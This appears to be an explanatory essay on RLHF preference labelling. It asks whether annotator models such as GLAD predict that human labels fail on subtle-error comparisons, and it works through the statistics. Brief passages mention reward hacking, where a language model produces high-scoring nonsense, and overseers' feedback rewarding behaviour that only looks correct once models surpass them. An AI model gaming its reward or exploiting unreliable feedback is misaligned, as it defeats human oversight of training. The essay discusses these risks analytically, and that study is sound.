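# Do difficulty-aware annotator models such as GLAD predict that human preference labels fail where RLHF most needs them?

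## Preference labels, reward models and the claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots, on people's judgements of the text they produce. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness or clarity, which nobody can write down as a formula. An annotator, often a contractor, reads a prompt with two answers (a *comparison*) and chooses the better one. The recorded choice is a *preference label*. Developers collect thousands of these labels and train the model to produce the kind of answer that annotators chose.

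Researchers who collect labels from crowds use statistical models to account for annotators' mistakes. One of these models, GLAD, estimates each annotator's ability and each item's difficulty from the labels alone, and gives labels on hard items a lower chance of being right. One could extend this to RLHF and claim that human labels fail on the hardest comparisons, which are also where training needs them most. Whether GLAD and related models support this claim depends on what "hard", "fail" and "need" mean, which depends on how RLHF uses labels.

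The running example is a comparison between two solutions to one problem. The prompt asks for the average speed of a driver who covers 60 km to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. Solution A is a terse calculation in which the way out takes two hours and the way back one, so the driver covers 120 km in three hours, an average of 40 km/h. Solution B is longer and reads better. It restates the problem, treats each leg under its own heading, and then gives the two speeds equal weight because the legs are equally long, which makes 45 km/h. That last step is wrong because the driver spends twice as long at the lower speed, so the lower speed should count double. A careful annotator chooses A, but a hurried one may well choose B. This problem is small enough for any reader to check, but in real training data the false step may be halfway down a long proof or in one line of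 a program.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of the procedure. The researchers, at OpenAI, worked with about 40 contractors and trained a language model in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for each prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors later preferred the outputs of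 a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

No human labelled anything in the last step. The annotators' knowledge and mistakes reached the language model through the reward model, which had generalised from their choices to answers they never saw.

RLHF collects choices between answers because people can tell a good answer from a bad one long before they could write the good one themselves. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this one of the core intuitions behind the method. The advantage shrinks in the average-speed example, because an annotator more or less has to solve the problem to judge solution B properly.

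To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives solution A a score of 1.5 and solution B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that an annotator chooses A is σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject that only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

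Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), over all the comparisons. Suppose the model already scores A one point above B. A label for A then gives a loss of 0.31 and pushes the scores apart with a gradient of 0.27, while a label for B gives a loss of 1.31 and pulls them together with a gradient of 0.73. So when the model already ranks a pair correctly, one wrong label moves it further than one correct label does.

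The formula also makes the reliability of a label depend only on the difference in score. If we replace that difference with the true difference in quality, the *reward gap* (Δ), Bradley–Terry implies that annotators seldom make mistakes when the gap is wide, even if it is hard to see, because the model has no term for that difficulty.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score. The penalty grows as the language model's answers drift away from those it gave before this stage. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the language model may produce nonsense that happens to score well. The penalty slows the drift, but it contains no information about which answers are correct, so it cannot repair a reward model that has learned to score fluent wrong solutions above terse right ones. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward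 model and trains the language model on the preference labels directly, depends on the labels just as much.

### One to five labels, and a vote

Human labels are expensive. Lambert gives an example of a small contract for preference data that costs about $500,000. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which documents a family of reward models, estimates that a single label costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes between ten seconds and five minutes. Five minutes is very little time to judge a long proof, though it is ample for the average-speed problem.

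On a fixed budget, labeling one comparison twice leaves another unlabeled. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) gives the example of 12,000 labels, which can cover 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times. Khetan and Lipton (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that labeling more examples once each is better when worker quality is above a threshold. Their threshold concerns workers, so it leaves open what to do about items that good workers label incorrectly.

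OpenAI's early teams usually collected one label per comparison. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this to get through as many comparisons as possible when training a model to summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues had most of their comparisons labelled by only one contractor each and gave cost as the reason. The practice has continued. To simulate typical RLHF data, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, took the MultiPref dataset, which has four labels for each of its 10,000 comparisons, and sampled one label per comparison. MultiPref is among the datasets with more labels per comparison, as is NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of its 12,000.

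When several labels exist, the standard practice is to take a majority vote. If three annotators judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. At p = 0.8 this is 0.90, so the vote removes about half the errors. At p = 0.5 the vote makes no difference, and at p = 0.4 it lowers accuracy to 35%. Voting therefore helps only when annotators are right more than half the time. On Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

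Majority voting also discards the margin, so a three-to-two vote and a five-to-none vote produce the same label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models trained on majority labels predicted much the same score difference whether annotators had split or agreed on a comparison. Training on every label separately did not fix this problem.

Some dataset builders do more than count votes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked three to five annotators to rate each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is). They kept the three ratings that lay closest together and dropped the comparison if even those three were more than two points apart. In the running example, two of five annotators might notice the false step and give −2 for solution A, while the other three miss it and give +2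 for solution B. The rule would drop the two correct ratings, keep the three +2 ratings, and record a clear preference for the wrong solution.

Filtering of this kind makes a dataset look reliable. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute this partly to the filtering and partly to strict recruitment. Zhang and colleagues kept all the labels and measured 0.27 on MultiPref and 0.39 on HelpSteer2. The datasets also differ in their prompts and annotators, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

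### Accuracy and agreement

Kappa measures *agreement*, which is whether annotators give the same label. *Accuracy* is the probability that a label matches the correct answer, where there is one. Agreement can be perfect when accuracy is zero. If all five annotators find solution B clear and choose it even though it is wrong, the reward model receives an incorrect label with no disagreement to indicate a problem.

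Agreement between annotators is a weak guide to their accuracy. Two annotators who judge independently, each right with probability p, agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 whether p is 0.9 or 0.1. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time. If every comparison had been equally hard, that rate would fit annotators who were right 83% of the time or 17% of the time equally well. The 17% figure is implausible for Reddit summaries as a whole, but agreement rates alone cannot rule it out for a narrower class of comparisons, such as those with a well-hidden false step.

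RLHF papers often report agreement instead of accuracy, and sometimes they report neither. Stiennon and colleagues use "labeler accuracy" to mean the rate at which labelers chose the summary that the researchers preferred. It was 77% on a subset where the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the standard was itself rather inconsistent. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

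This is defensible because many comparisons have no correct answer. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what developers use in those cases, such as the choice between two poems. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption that usually goes with this view, which is that a label is a random draw from the population. If 70% of people prefer B, an annotator chooses B with probability 0.7. On that assumption, a label for solution B accurately records what most people like, so it isn't an error.

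The claim about RLHF can only concern comparisons that have a standard independent of the annotators, by which solution A is better whatever they choose. The standard may be relative. As Lambert points out in his textbook, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may contain mistakes. An annotator's consistency does not provide this standard. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and who may give the same labels month after month while measuring something other than what the developers intended.

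### The claim in four premises

Researchers have worried about subtle errors since they began training language models this way. Stiennon and colleagues remarked in 2020 that a summariser's made-up facts are easy to spot and do little damage, but they expected later systems to make mistakes that are harder to see and more dangerous. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that once models surpass the people who supervise them, feedback becomes unreliable and can reward behaviour that only appears correct. *Deep Learning for Physicists* raises the possibility that labelers also mark down correct answers they cannot follow. The general problem of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves is usually called scalable oversight.

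One can hold this worry without any statistical model of annotators. To say that models such as GLAD *predict* it is to say more, and it takes four premises:

1. Labels on harder items are less accurate.
2. Comparisons that turn on a subtle error of fact or reasoning are hard in the sense that the models give the word.
3. RLHF needs accurate labels on those comparisons more than on others.
4. The models predict the failure and do not merely assume it.

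Testing the first premise empirically requires items whose correct answers were established independently of the annotators, because agreement among annotators alone cannot show whether the premise is true.

The second concerns what GLAD's difficulty number means. GLAD infers a single number for each item from the labels, and that number has to cover different kinds of difficulty. The average-speed comparison is hard because the mistake in solution B is easy to miss, while other comparisons are hard because the answers are nearly equal in quality or because tastes differ. If all five annotators choose B, it is an open question whether a model given only their labels would rate the average-speed comparison as hard at all.

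The third premise concerns training rather than annotators. A developer who has an answer key can have a program mark 40 km/h as right and 45 km/h as wrong, without an annotator. Wang and colleagues observe that even developers who train on such automatic checks stress the need for human feedback where an answer cannot easily be verified. The premise therefore depends on how many of the comparisons left to people contain errors that people miss, and on how much a wrong label on those comparisons harms the finished model.

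The last premise is a point of logic. If a model's equations already make accuracy fall as difficulty rises, the fitted values will show that pattern, so finding it there is not evidence that the labels behave that way. To predict something about preference labels, the model has to imply a result that the labels could contradict.

These premises can fail separately. If the first three are true and the fourth is false, the worry about RLHF is sound, but GLAD does not support it. If the second is false, GLAD may be right about difficulty and still give a developer no information about solution B. The sections that follow therefore test each premise in turn, starting with what GLAD's equations contain.

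## How GLAD estimates ability and difficulty together

GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties, comes from computer vision. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) introduced it for labelling very large sets of photographs with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Nobody knew the correct label of most images, how careful any given worker was, or which images were hard. GLAD covers items with two possible labels, so it applies unchanged to a choice between solution A and solution B.

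### The formula

GLAD gives each annotator an *ability*, α, and each item an *ease*, β. The probability that an annotator labels an item correctly is

P(label correct) = σ(αβ)

where σ is the same sigmoid function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Put another way, the log-odds of a correct label, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal αβ.

Ease is always positive. Difficulty is its inverse, 1/β, and runs from 0, for an item that anyone with some ability labels correctly, to infinity, for an item that even the best annotator has only a 50% chance of labeling correctly. Ability can take any value. An annotator with α = 0 is guessing, and one with a very large α is almost always right. An annotator with a negative α, whom Whitehill and colleagues call adversarial, can tell the two classes apart but tends to give the opposite label, out of malice or because they misread an instruction.

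| Annotator | Ability (α) | Ease (β) | αβ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.953 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.550 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 (limit) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expert | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.646 |

An ordinary annotator is right 95% of the time on an easy item and 55% of the time on a hard one. Because GLAD multiplies ability by ease, difficulty also shrinks the expert's advantage. At β = 1, the expert is right 95% of the time and the ordinary annotator 73%, a gap of 22 points. At β = 0.2, the gap is about 10 points. If the average-speed comparison had an ease of 0.2, then under GLAD, hiring a mathematician to judge it would help only a little. The assumption that difficulty shrinks the expert's advantage is strong, and it is doubtful for an error that a trained reader spots at once.

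An annotator with negative ability becomes more accurate as items get harder. With α = −1, accuracy is 5% on an easy item (β = 3) and 45% on a hard one (β = 0.2). In GLAD, difficulty therefore lowers accuracy only for annotators with positive ability. Greater difficulty moves accuracy towards 50% from either side, so an annotator with positive ability never falls below 50% on any item.

### Estimating everything at once

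GLAD is given neither the correct labels nor the annotators' abilities, so it estimates both with expectation-maximisation (EM). This standard algorithm guesses one set of unknowns, uses the guess to improve the other set, and repeats until the estimates barely change. A developer who knew the labels could estimate ability by counting mistakes, and knowing everyone's ability would let the developer work out the labels by weighting votes.

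The *E-step* uses the current abilities and ease values to compute the probability that each answer is correct. For a comparison between A and B, the probability that A is better is proportional to its prior probability, multiplied by σ(αβ) for every annotator who chose A and by 1 − σ(αβ) for every annotator who chose B. The calculation for B uses B's prior and swaps the two factors, and dividing each result by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The E-step assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of one another, given the true answer and the parameters.

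Suppose three annotators, all with ability 1, judge the average-speed comparison, which has a current ease of 1. Each has a 0.731 chance of being right. Two choose solution B and one chooses solution A. The probability of these votes is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.269 if B is better and 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.731 if A is better. With an even prior, the probability that B is the better solution is 0.73.

The *M-step* keeps those probabilities fixed and adjusts the abilities and ease values to fit them better. It does this by following two gradients. In both of them, c stands for the probability, from the E-step, that a particular label is correct:

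change in an annotator's ability: the sum, over the items they labelled, of β × (c − σ(αβ))

change in an item's ease: the sum, over the annotators who labelled it, of α × (c − σ(αβ))

*Distributed Labeling of Massive Datasets* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009), an earlier talk on the same model, describes the bracket as the difference between how often the annotator now appears to be right and how often the model predicted they would be. An annotator's estimated ability goes up when they do better than predicted, and an item's estimated ease goes up when its labels look better than predicted. The equations have no closed-form solution, so the algorithm climbs the gradient in small steps and then returns to the E-step.

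In the example, the two annotators who chose B have c = 0.73, which equals the model's expected value, so their estimated abilities don't change. The annotator who chose A has c = 0.27, which is 0.46 below the expected value, so the estimates of this annotator's ability and the comparison's ease both fall. This annotator gave the correct label but is rated less able because the other two outvoted them. If all three had chosen B, the E-step would have given B a probability of 0.95, c would have been above the expected 0.73 for every annotator, and the comparison's estimated ease would have risen. The algorithm has no access to the correct label, so these updates would be the same whether or not B was correct.

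Ease also determines how much a mistake lowers an annotator's estimated ability. For an annotator with ability 1, a label that is certainly wrong produces a downward gradient on ability of 2.86 if the item's ease is 3, but only 0.11 if it is 0.2. GLAD therefore penalizes errors less on items it estimates to be hard, so its difficulty estimates affect how much weight it gives each annotator's labels.

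EM guarantees only a local best fit, but the starting point seems to matter little. Whitehill and colleagues ran the algorithm 50 times from random starting values on simulated labels for 2,000 images. The share of correct final labels averaged 85.74%, with a standard deviation of 0.024 percentage points. On a real database of a million images, the algorithm took about ten minutes on one processor core.

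### What the priors do

The labels alone do not determine the parameters. If we double every ability and halve every ease, every product αβ stays the same, and so do the model's predictions. An ease of 0.2 is therefore meaningful only once we fix the scale of ability. Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, note the same scaling ambiguity in a related model of their own. The labels are also equally probable if we flip the sign of every ability and swap every correct answer, so we cannot tell from them alone whether the annotators are good or consistently give the wrong answer.

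GLAD settles both questions with priors, which are assumptions about the parameters made before seeing any labels. Whitehill and colleagues gave ability a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and gave the logarithm of ease the same distribution, which keeps ease positive. Under these priors, about one annotator in six has negative ability. The median item has an ease of 2.7, so an annotator of ability 1 would label it correctly 94% of the time. Fewer than one item in 200 has an ease below 0.2. The standard version of GLAD therefore assumes that most items are easy and very hard ones are rare. The prior on ability has little effect once an annotator has given thousands of labels, but the prior on ease keeps much of its influence because each item's β is estimated from only a few labels.

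With one label per item and an even prior on the two answers, the labels don't affect GLAD's estimates of annotator ability or item ease. The E-step gives the label a probability of σ(αβ) of being correct, and the M-step subtracts σ(αβ) from it, which leaves zero. A lone label has a probability of one half whatever the annotator's ability and the item's ease. Most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons had a single label, and on such data GLAD would return its priors. A second label adds only whether the two annotators agree.

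*Gold items*, whose correct label the developer already knows, give the model information beyond the annotators' labels. Whitehill and colleagues "clamp" the label of such an item by setting the prior probability of the known answer very close to 1, so that the E-step returns that answer whatever the annotators chose. If the comparison labelled by the three annotators is clamped to solution A, the two who chose B have brackets of −0.73 and their estimated abilities fall, while the one who chose A has a bracket of +0.27 and a rising estimate. Without the known answer, the estimates moved in the opposite directions. The new abilities then affect the weights on these annotators' labels for every other comparison. For a comparison without a known answer, ease still depends on its own few labels, and gold items help only by improving the weights on those labels.

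### Why difficulty changes confidence and not the choice

GLAD's main result for preference data follows from the E-step in a few lines. Each annotator who chose A multiplies the odds in favour of A by σ(αβ) / (1 − σ(αβ)), which equals e^(αβ). Each annotator who chose B divides the odds by the same kind of factor. With two classes and an even prior, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

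log-odds that A is better = β × (total ability of those who chose A − total ability of those who chose B)

All the annotators judged the same comparison, so β multiplies every term and factors out of the sum. Since β is positive, it can change the size of the total but not its sign. For given abilities, GLAD therefore chooses the same answer however easy or hard the comparison is, though with different confidence.

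Suppose that an expert with ability 3 chooses solution A, and two novices with ability 0.5 each choose solution B. The expert's ability exceeds the novices' combined ability by 3 − 1 = 2, so GLAD favors A, even though most annotators chose B. GLAD multiplies this difference by the item's ease to calculate the probability that A is correct, which is σ(2) = 0.88 at an ease of 1 and σ(0.4) = 0.60 at an ease of 0.2.

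The result holds exactly with an even prior, which is the natural choice when the order of the answers is random. An uneven prior, which a developer might use if they have reason to think B is usually better, weakens the result slightly. It adds a constant to the log-odds, and on a very hard item that constant can outweigh the votes.

A developer who runs GLAD and keeps only the chosen labels loses the direct effect of the difficulty estimates. To use those estimates, the developer also has to keep the confidence in each label, for instance to give uncertain labels less weight in training. Otherwise, difficulty can affect the choice of label only through the ability estimates, which the M-step bases partly on which items each annotator got wrong.

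### Dawid–Skene and item response theory

GLAD combines two older lines of work. The first began in medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true response. Their model gives each annotator a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the annotator gives each label for each true class. With two classes, two rates determine the matrix. For example, an annotator might choose A in 70% of comparisons where A is better and B in 95% of those where B is better.

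The Dawid–Skene matrix can record an annotator's lean towards one class, but GLAD cannot. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, prove that in GLAD an annotator's accuracy on a given item is the same whichever class is true. This may matter little for preference labels, since the order of the two answers is usually arbitrary. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, recommend models with a single accuracy rate when the categories have no natural order, and their example is a preference between two consumer brands. GLAD's limitation would matter more if annotators leaned towards longer answers, which a Dawid–Skene model could detect if the developer recorded each label as "longer" or "shorter" instead of "first" or "second".

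Dawid–Skene does not model item difficulty. It treats an annotator as equally reliable on every item of the same class, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2015) point out in *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*. In the running example, an annotator who chooses correctly in 80% of comparisons would have an 80% chance of being right on both the average-speed problem and a comparison where one answer is gibberish.

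The idea of item difficulty comes from educational testing, where *item response theory* models the chance that a particular student answers a particular question correctly. Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. It gives the probability of a correct answer as σ(α − b), where α is the student's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The two-parameter model changes this to σ(δ(α − b)), where δ is the question's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. Examiners have an answer key, and Whitehill and colleagues describe GLAD as an item response model for the case where the key is missing.

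| Model | P(label correct) | Item difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | one rate per annotator and true class | none |
| Rasch | σ(α − b) | shifts the log-odds |
| Two-parameter | σ(δ(α − b)) | shifts and scales the log-odds |
| GLAD | σ(αβ) | scales the log-odds |

GLAD is the two-parameter model with b fixed at zero, which Han and colleagues include in their list of reduced models. GLAD's ease is what test designers call discrimination. Ability makes little difference on a hard item in GLAD, whereas a hard item in the Rasch model demands a lot of ability. For example, if b rises from 0 to 2 in the Rasch model, annotators with abilities of 3 and 1 fall from 95% and 73% accuracy to 73% and 27%. The gap between them in log-odds stays at 2, but the weaker annotator is now wrong most of the time. In GLAD, a harder item would bring both accuracies closer to 50%.

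The rule that difficulty never changes the choice also depends on GLAD's multiplication. In a Rasch-style model with unknown answers, the log-odds in favour of the expert's answer over the two novices' answer are 2 + b, where b is the item's difficulty. The model chooses the expert's answer when b is above −2, but the novices' answer on a very easy item with b = −3. This is reasonable, since two people are unlikely to make the same mistake on an easy question. GLAD would still choose the expert's answer, and with more confidence than on a hard item.

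Zhou and colleagues argue that a comparison of difficulty between two items should not depend on which annotators took part, a principle that favours the subtractive form. In the Rasch model, which has that form, the log-odds of a correct label differ between two items by the same amount for every annotator. In GLAD the difference is α(β₁ − β₂), which is large for an expert, zero for a guesser and negative for an inverter. GLAD therefore has no measure of how much harder one item is than another that holds for all annotators. Its form is one convenient way to model difficulty among several, and any argument about RLHF that relies on the exact form depends on that modelling choice.

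### Experiments on simulated labels

Whitehill and colleagues first tested GLAD on data generated from its own formula. They simulated between 4 and 20 annotators, each labelling 2,000 images, and drew the abilities and ease values from the priors described above. The estimates of both parameters approached the true values as the number of annotators grew. GLAD also recovered more correct labels than majority vote, especially when there were few annotators, and it found the correct label on many images that most annotators had labelled incorrectly. These results show that the algorithm works when its assumptions are true, but not that real annotators satisfy them.

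A second simulation tested whether modelling difficulty reduces labelling errors. Fifty annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone labelled the easy images correctly. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad annotators 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4%, and majority vote 11.2%.

The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25:1, which cannot be correct. With 48 good annotators out of 50, the majority would almost never be wrong, even on the hard images. The reverse ratio, which means one or two good annotators in a group of 50, fits the published majority-vote error of 11.2%. With two good annotators, the majority is wrong on about 21% of the hard images, or 10.5% of all images. With one, it is wrong on about 12.4% of all images. The earlier talk by Whitehill and colleagues describes a similar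 simulation with 30 annotators, a stated ratio of 10:1 and a majority-vote error of 9%. That ratio is also reversed, since three good annotators and 27 bad ones give an error of 9%.

With the ratio corrected, the simulation shows how difficulty can change the chosen label through the estimates of ability. Dawid–Skene averages over easy and hard images, so a good annotator appears to be 97.5% accurate and a bad one 77%. In log-odds, a good annotator's vote is then worth about three bad ones. But everyone agrees on the easy images, and on the hard ones the accuracies are 95% and 54%, so a good annotator's vote should be worth about 18 bad ones. Dawid–Skene therefore lets many bad annotators, who are nearly guessing on the hard images, outvote the one or two good ones. GLAD can instead assign the easy images a very high ease and estimate ability from the hard ones.

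The simulation favours GLAD, since one ability per annotator and one ease per item reproduce the simulation's accuracy table almost exactly. The simulation also depends on the bad annotators being slightly better than chance on hard images, at 54% accuracy. If their accuracy were 46%, a large group of them would form a majority for the wrong label, and no ease value in GLAD gives a competent annotator an accuracy below 50%.

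### Experiments on real labels

The first test with human annotators used *Greebles*, computer-drawn figures of two "genders" whose horn-like organs point either up or down. Whitehill and colleagues posted 100 small images on Mechanical Turk and had 10 people label each one's gender. The correct answers were certain because a computer had drawn the figures. They then drew random samples of two to eight labels per image, 100 times for each sample size. GLAD recovered more correct genders than majority vote at every sample size. Some of its advantage with an even number of labels came from ties, which majority vote has no good way to break.

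The second, harder test was to distinguish *Duchenne smiles* from social ones in photographs. A Duchenne smile expresses real enjoyment and tightens a muscle around the eyes, which a merely social smile does not. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers gave 3,572 labels to 160 photographs, and two certified experts in coding facial expressions supplied the reference labels. GLAD matched the experts on 78.12% of the images and majority vote on 71.88%. The researchers also added thousands of random labels and, in a separate run, hundreds of deliberately inverted ones. Majority vote got much worse and GLAD barely changed, because GLAD gave the inverters negative abilities and counted their votes in reverse.

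On the original labels, GLAD got ten more photographs right than majority vote, 125 against 115. That gain also depends on the exact set of labels. *Exploiting Structure in Crowdsourcing Tasks via Latent Factor Models*, by Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan, reran the comparison 100 times with a random fifth of the labels removed, and GLAD averaged 75.4% to majority vote's 72.9%. The paper adds that experts agree with one another on this task only about 80% of the time, so the reference labels contain errors too. The dataset also has more than 3,200 labels, the most that twenty people could produce by labelling 160 images once each, so some workers must have labelled the same image more than once. GLAD wrongly treats those repeats as independent opinions.

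GLAD does not always outperform other methods. On an easier task, telling men's faces from women's, Whitehill and colleagues trained one image classifier on GLAD's labels and another on majority-vote labels, and the two performed about equally well. They suggested that the task was too easy for differences in ability to matter. Lakshminarayanan and Teh tested a multi-class version of GLAD on two sets of ratings of web search results, and Dawid–Skene beat it on both. On one set, GLAD's estimates had almost no correlation with the expert ratings (−0.05), while majority vote's correlation was 0.32.

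Results were also mixed in a larger benchmark by Singer and colleagues, which compared the methods on 16 real two-class datasets using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class. Dawid–Skene averaged 0.844, GLAD 0.812 and majority vote 0.809. Where items had fewer than five labels each, GLAD fell to 0.732, below majority vote at 0.786. One of GLAD's worst results was on a bird-recognition dataset with 39 labels per image, where it found 40% of the images in the rarer class, compared with 56% for majority vote and 85% for Dawid–Skene. More labels per image did not help there, probably because the annotators' errors ran mostly in one direction. Dawid–Skene can represent that pattern in its confusion matrix, but GLAD has only a single ability score for each annotator. On the Duchenne photographs, GLAD still had the best overall score but found fewer of the Duchenne smiles than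 majority vote did.

Taking difficulty into account sometimes, but not always, improves the final labels. These results have limited bearing on the claim about RLHF because none of the scores measures whether the items that GLAD rates as hard are the ones that people label incorrectly. Whitehill and colleagues compared estimated ease with true ease only in simulations, where the formula itself had produced the labels.

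### Does GLAD predict the failure or assume it?

As stated, the fourth premise is false for GLAD, because the model assumes that labels fail on hard items. In its formula, the accuracy of every annotator with positive ability falls as ease falls, whatever the labels are. If real annotators were more careful on hard items and made most of their mistakes on easy ones, GLAD would still assign low ease to the items with the most disagreement and report low accuracy on them.

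What the labels do supply is which items are hard, or more exactly, on which items annotators disagree. Suppose that five annotators, all with ability 1, judge a comparison, and that GLAD's standard priors apply. Holding the abilities fixed and solving for the best-fitting ease gives one row for each way the vote can split:

| Vote | Estimated ease (β) | Implied accuracy of each annotator | Confidence in the majority's answer |
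|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 3.95 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 4–1 | 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 3–2 | 1.03 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Only the vote splits in the table come from the annotators. The formula and the priors convert each level of disagreement into an estimated accuracy. In the last row, the priors raise each annotator's estimated accuracy to 74%, whereas the best fit to a three-to-two vote without them would be an ease of zero and an accuracy of 50%. As a result, five labels can hardly ever lead GLAD to estimate that a comparison is as hard as the β = 0.2 examples above. The first row applies to every unanimous vote, including one in which all five annotators made the same mistake about average speed.

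Current advice on using GLAD also refers to disagreement. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to using language models as annotators in business research, recommends GLAD when items vary a lot in difficulty and the researcher wants to know which ones cause disagreement. GLAD is suited to this task, which does not require knowing the correct answers.

GLAD's testable predictions are about how often annotators agree. If annotators are right 80% of the time on every item, and each item gets five independent labels, about 33% of items should get unanimous votes. If annotators are always right on half the items and right 60% of the time on the other half, their average accuracy is still 80%, but about 54% of items should get unanimous votes. A model without item difficulty cannot produce the second pattern from annotators like these, so a developer can tell which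 description fits better by counting how often the votes split.

Han and colleagues ran a check of this kind on two real datasets. In one, five dentists had looked for tooth decay in about 4,000 X-rays. In the other, nearly 200 Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether one sentence follows from another. They fitted several models, generated artificial labels from each, and compared the number of positive votes per item with the real counts. Dawid–Skene produced too many items with a middling number of positive votes. Models that also included item difficulty came closer to the real distribution, though they used the subtractive form from item response theory instead of GLAD's product. Labels can therefore show that annotators agree more on some items than on others, and real labels have contradicted the assumption that all items are equally hard.

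Checking whether agreement reflects accuracy requires known correct answers. A fair test would estimate each item's ease from one group's labels, without showing the algorithm the correct answers, and then measure how often a second group labels the same items correctly. If the second group's accuracy did not fall as estimated ease fell, GLAD would be wrong about those items. Whitehill and colleagues could have run this test on the Greeble images, whose correct labels were certain, but they used those correct labels only to score the final labels.

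## Four ways a comparison can be hard

GLAD's single ease value has to cover four kinds of difficulty. Answers to the average-speed problem illustrate three of them.

In a *near tie*, the two answers are almost equally good. For example, both solutions divide 120 km by three hours, and one also restates the question. Annotators have little basis for choosing between them, and picking the worse one does little harm.

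In a *hidden difference*, one answer is much better but annotators cannot easily tell. For example, two solutions to an average-speed problem have the same length and layout, but one correctly divides the total distance by the total time, while the other averages the two speeds to get 45 km/h. An annotator who doesn't check that step has no reason to favour either solution, and guesses.

A *misleading comparison* also has a large reward gap, but the worse answer looks better. Solutions A and B are misleading for hurried annotators because the wrong solution has the headings and the fuller explanation.

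In a *contested comparison*, people differ in taste or values and nobody is mistaken. Zhang and colleagues give an example from MultiPref in which a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer goes through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person.

Comparisons that depend on a subtle error are hidden differences or misleading comparisons. If the models assign high difficulty mostly to near ties and contested comparisons instead, the second premise of the claim about RLHF fails.

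### What Bradley–Terry assumes about annotators

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions about annotators under which the Bradley–Terry formula holds. The paper assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, and that an annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and chooses the one with the higher total. It also assumes that, for every comparison, the difference between the two biases varies across annotators according to the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. The probability that an annotator chooses the better answer is then σ(|Δ|), where Δ is the difference between the two true values.

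The assumption that matters here is the centre at zero. It means that annotators, on average, don't overrate either answer. Suppose instead that they overrate the worse answer by an amount m, which can differ from one comparison to the next. Accuracy then becomes σ(|Δ| − m), and the kinds of comparison come apart:

| Comparison | Reward gap | Overrating of the worse answer (m) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
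| Near tie | 0.2 | 0 | 55% |
| Hidden difference | 3 | 2.8 | 55% |
| Misleading comparison | 3 | 4 | 27% |

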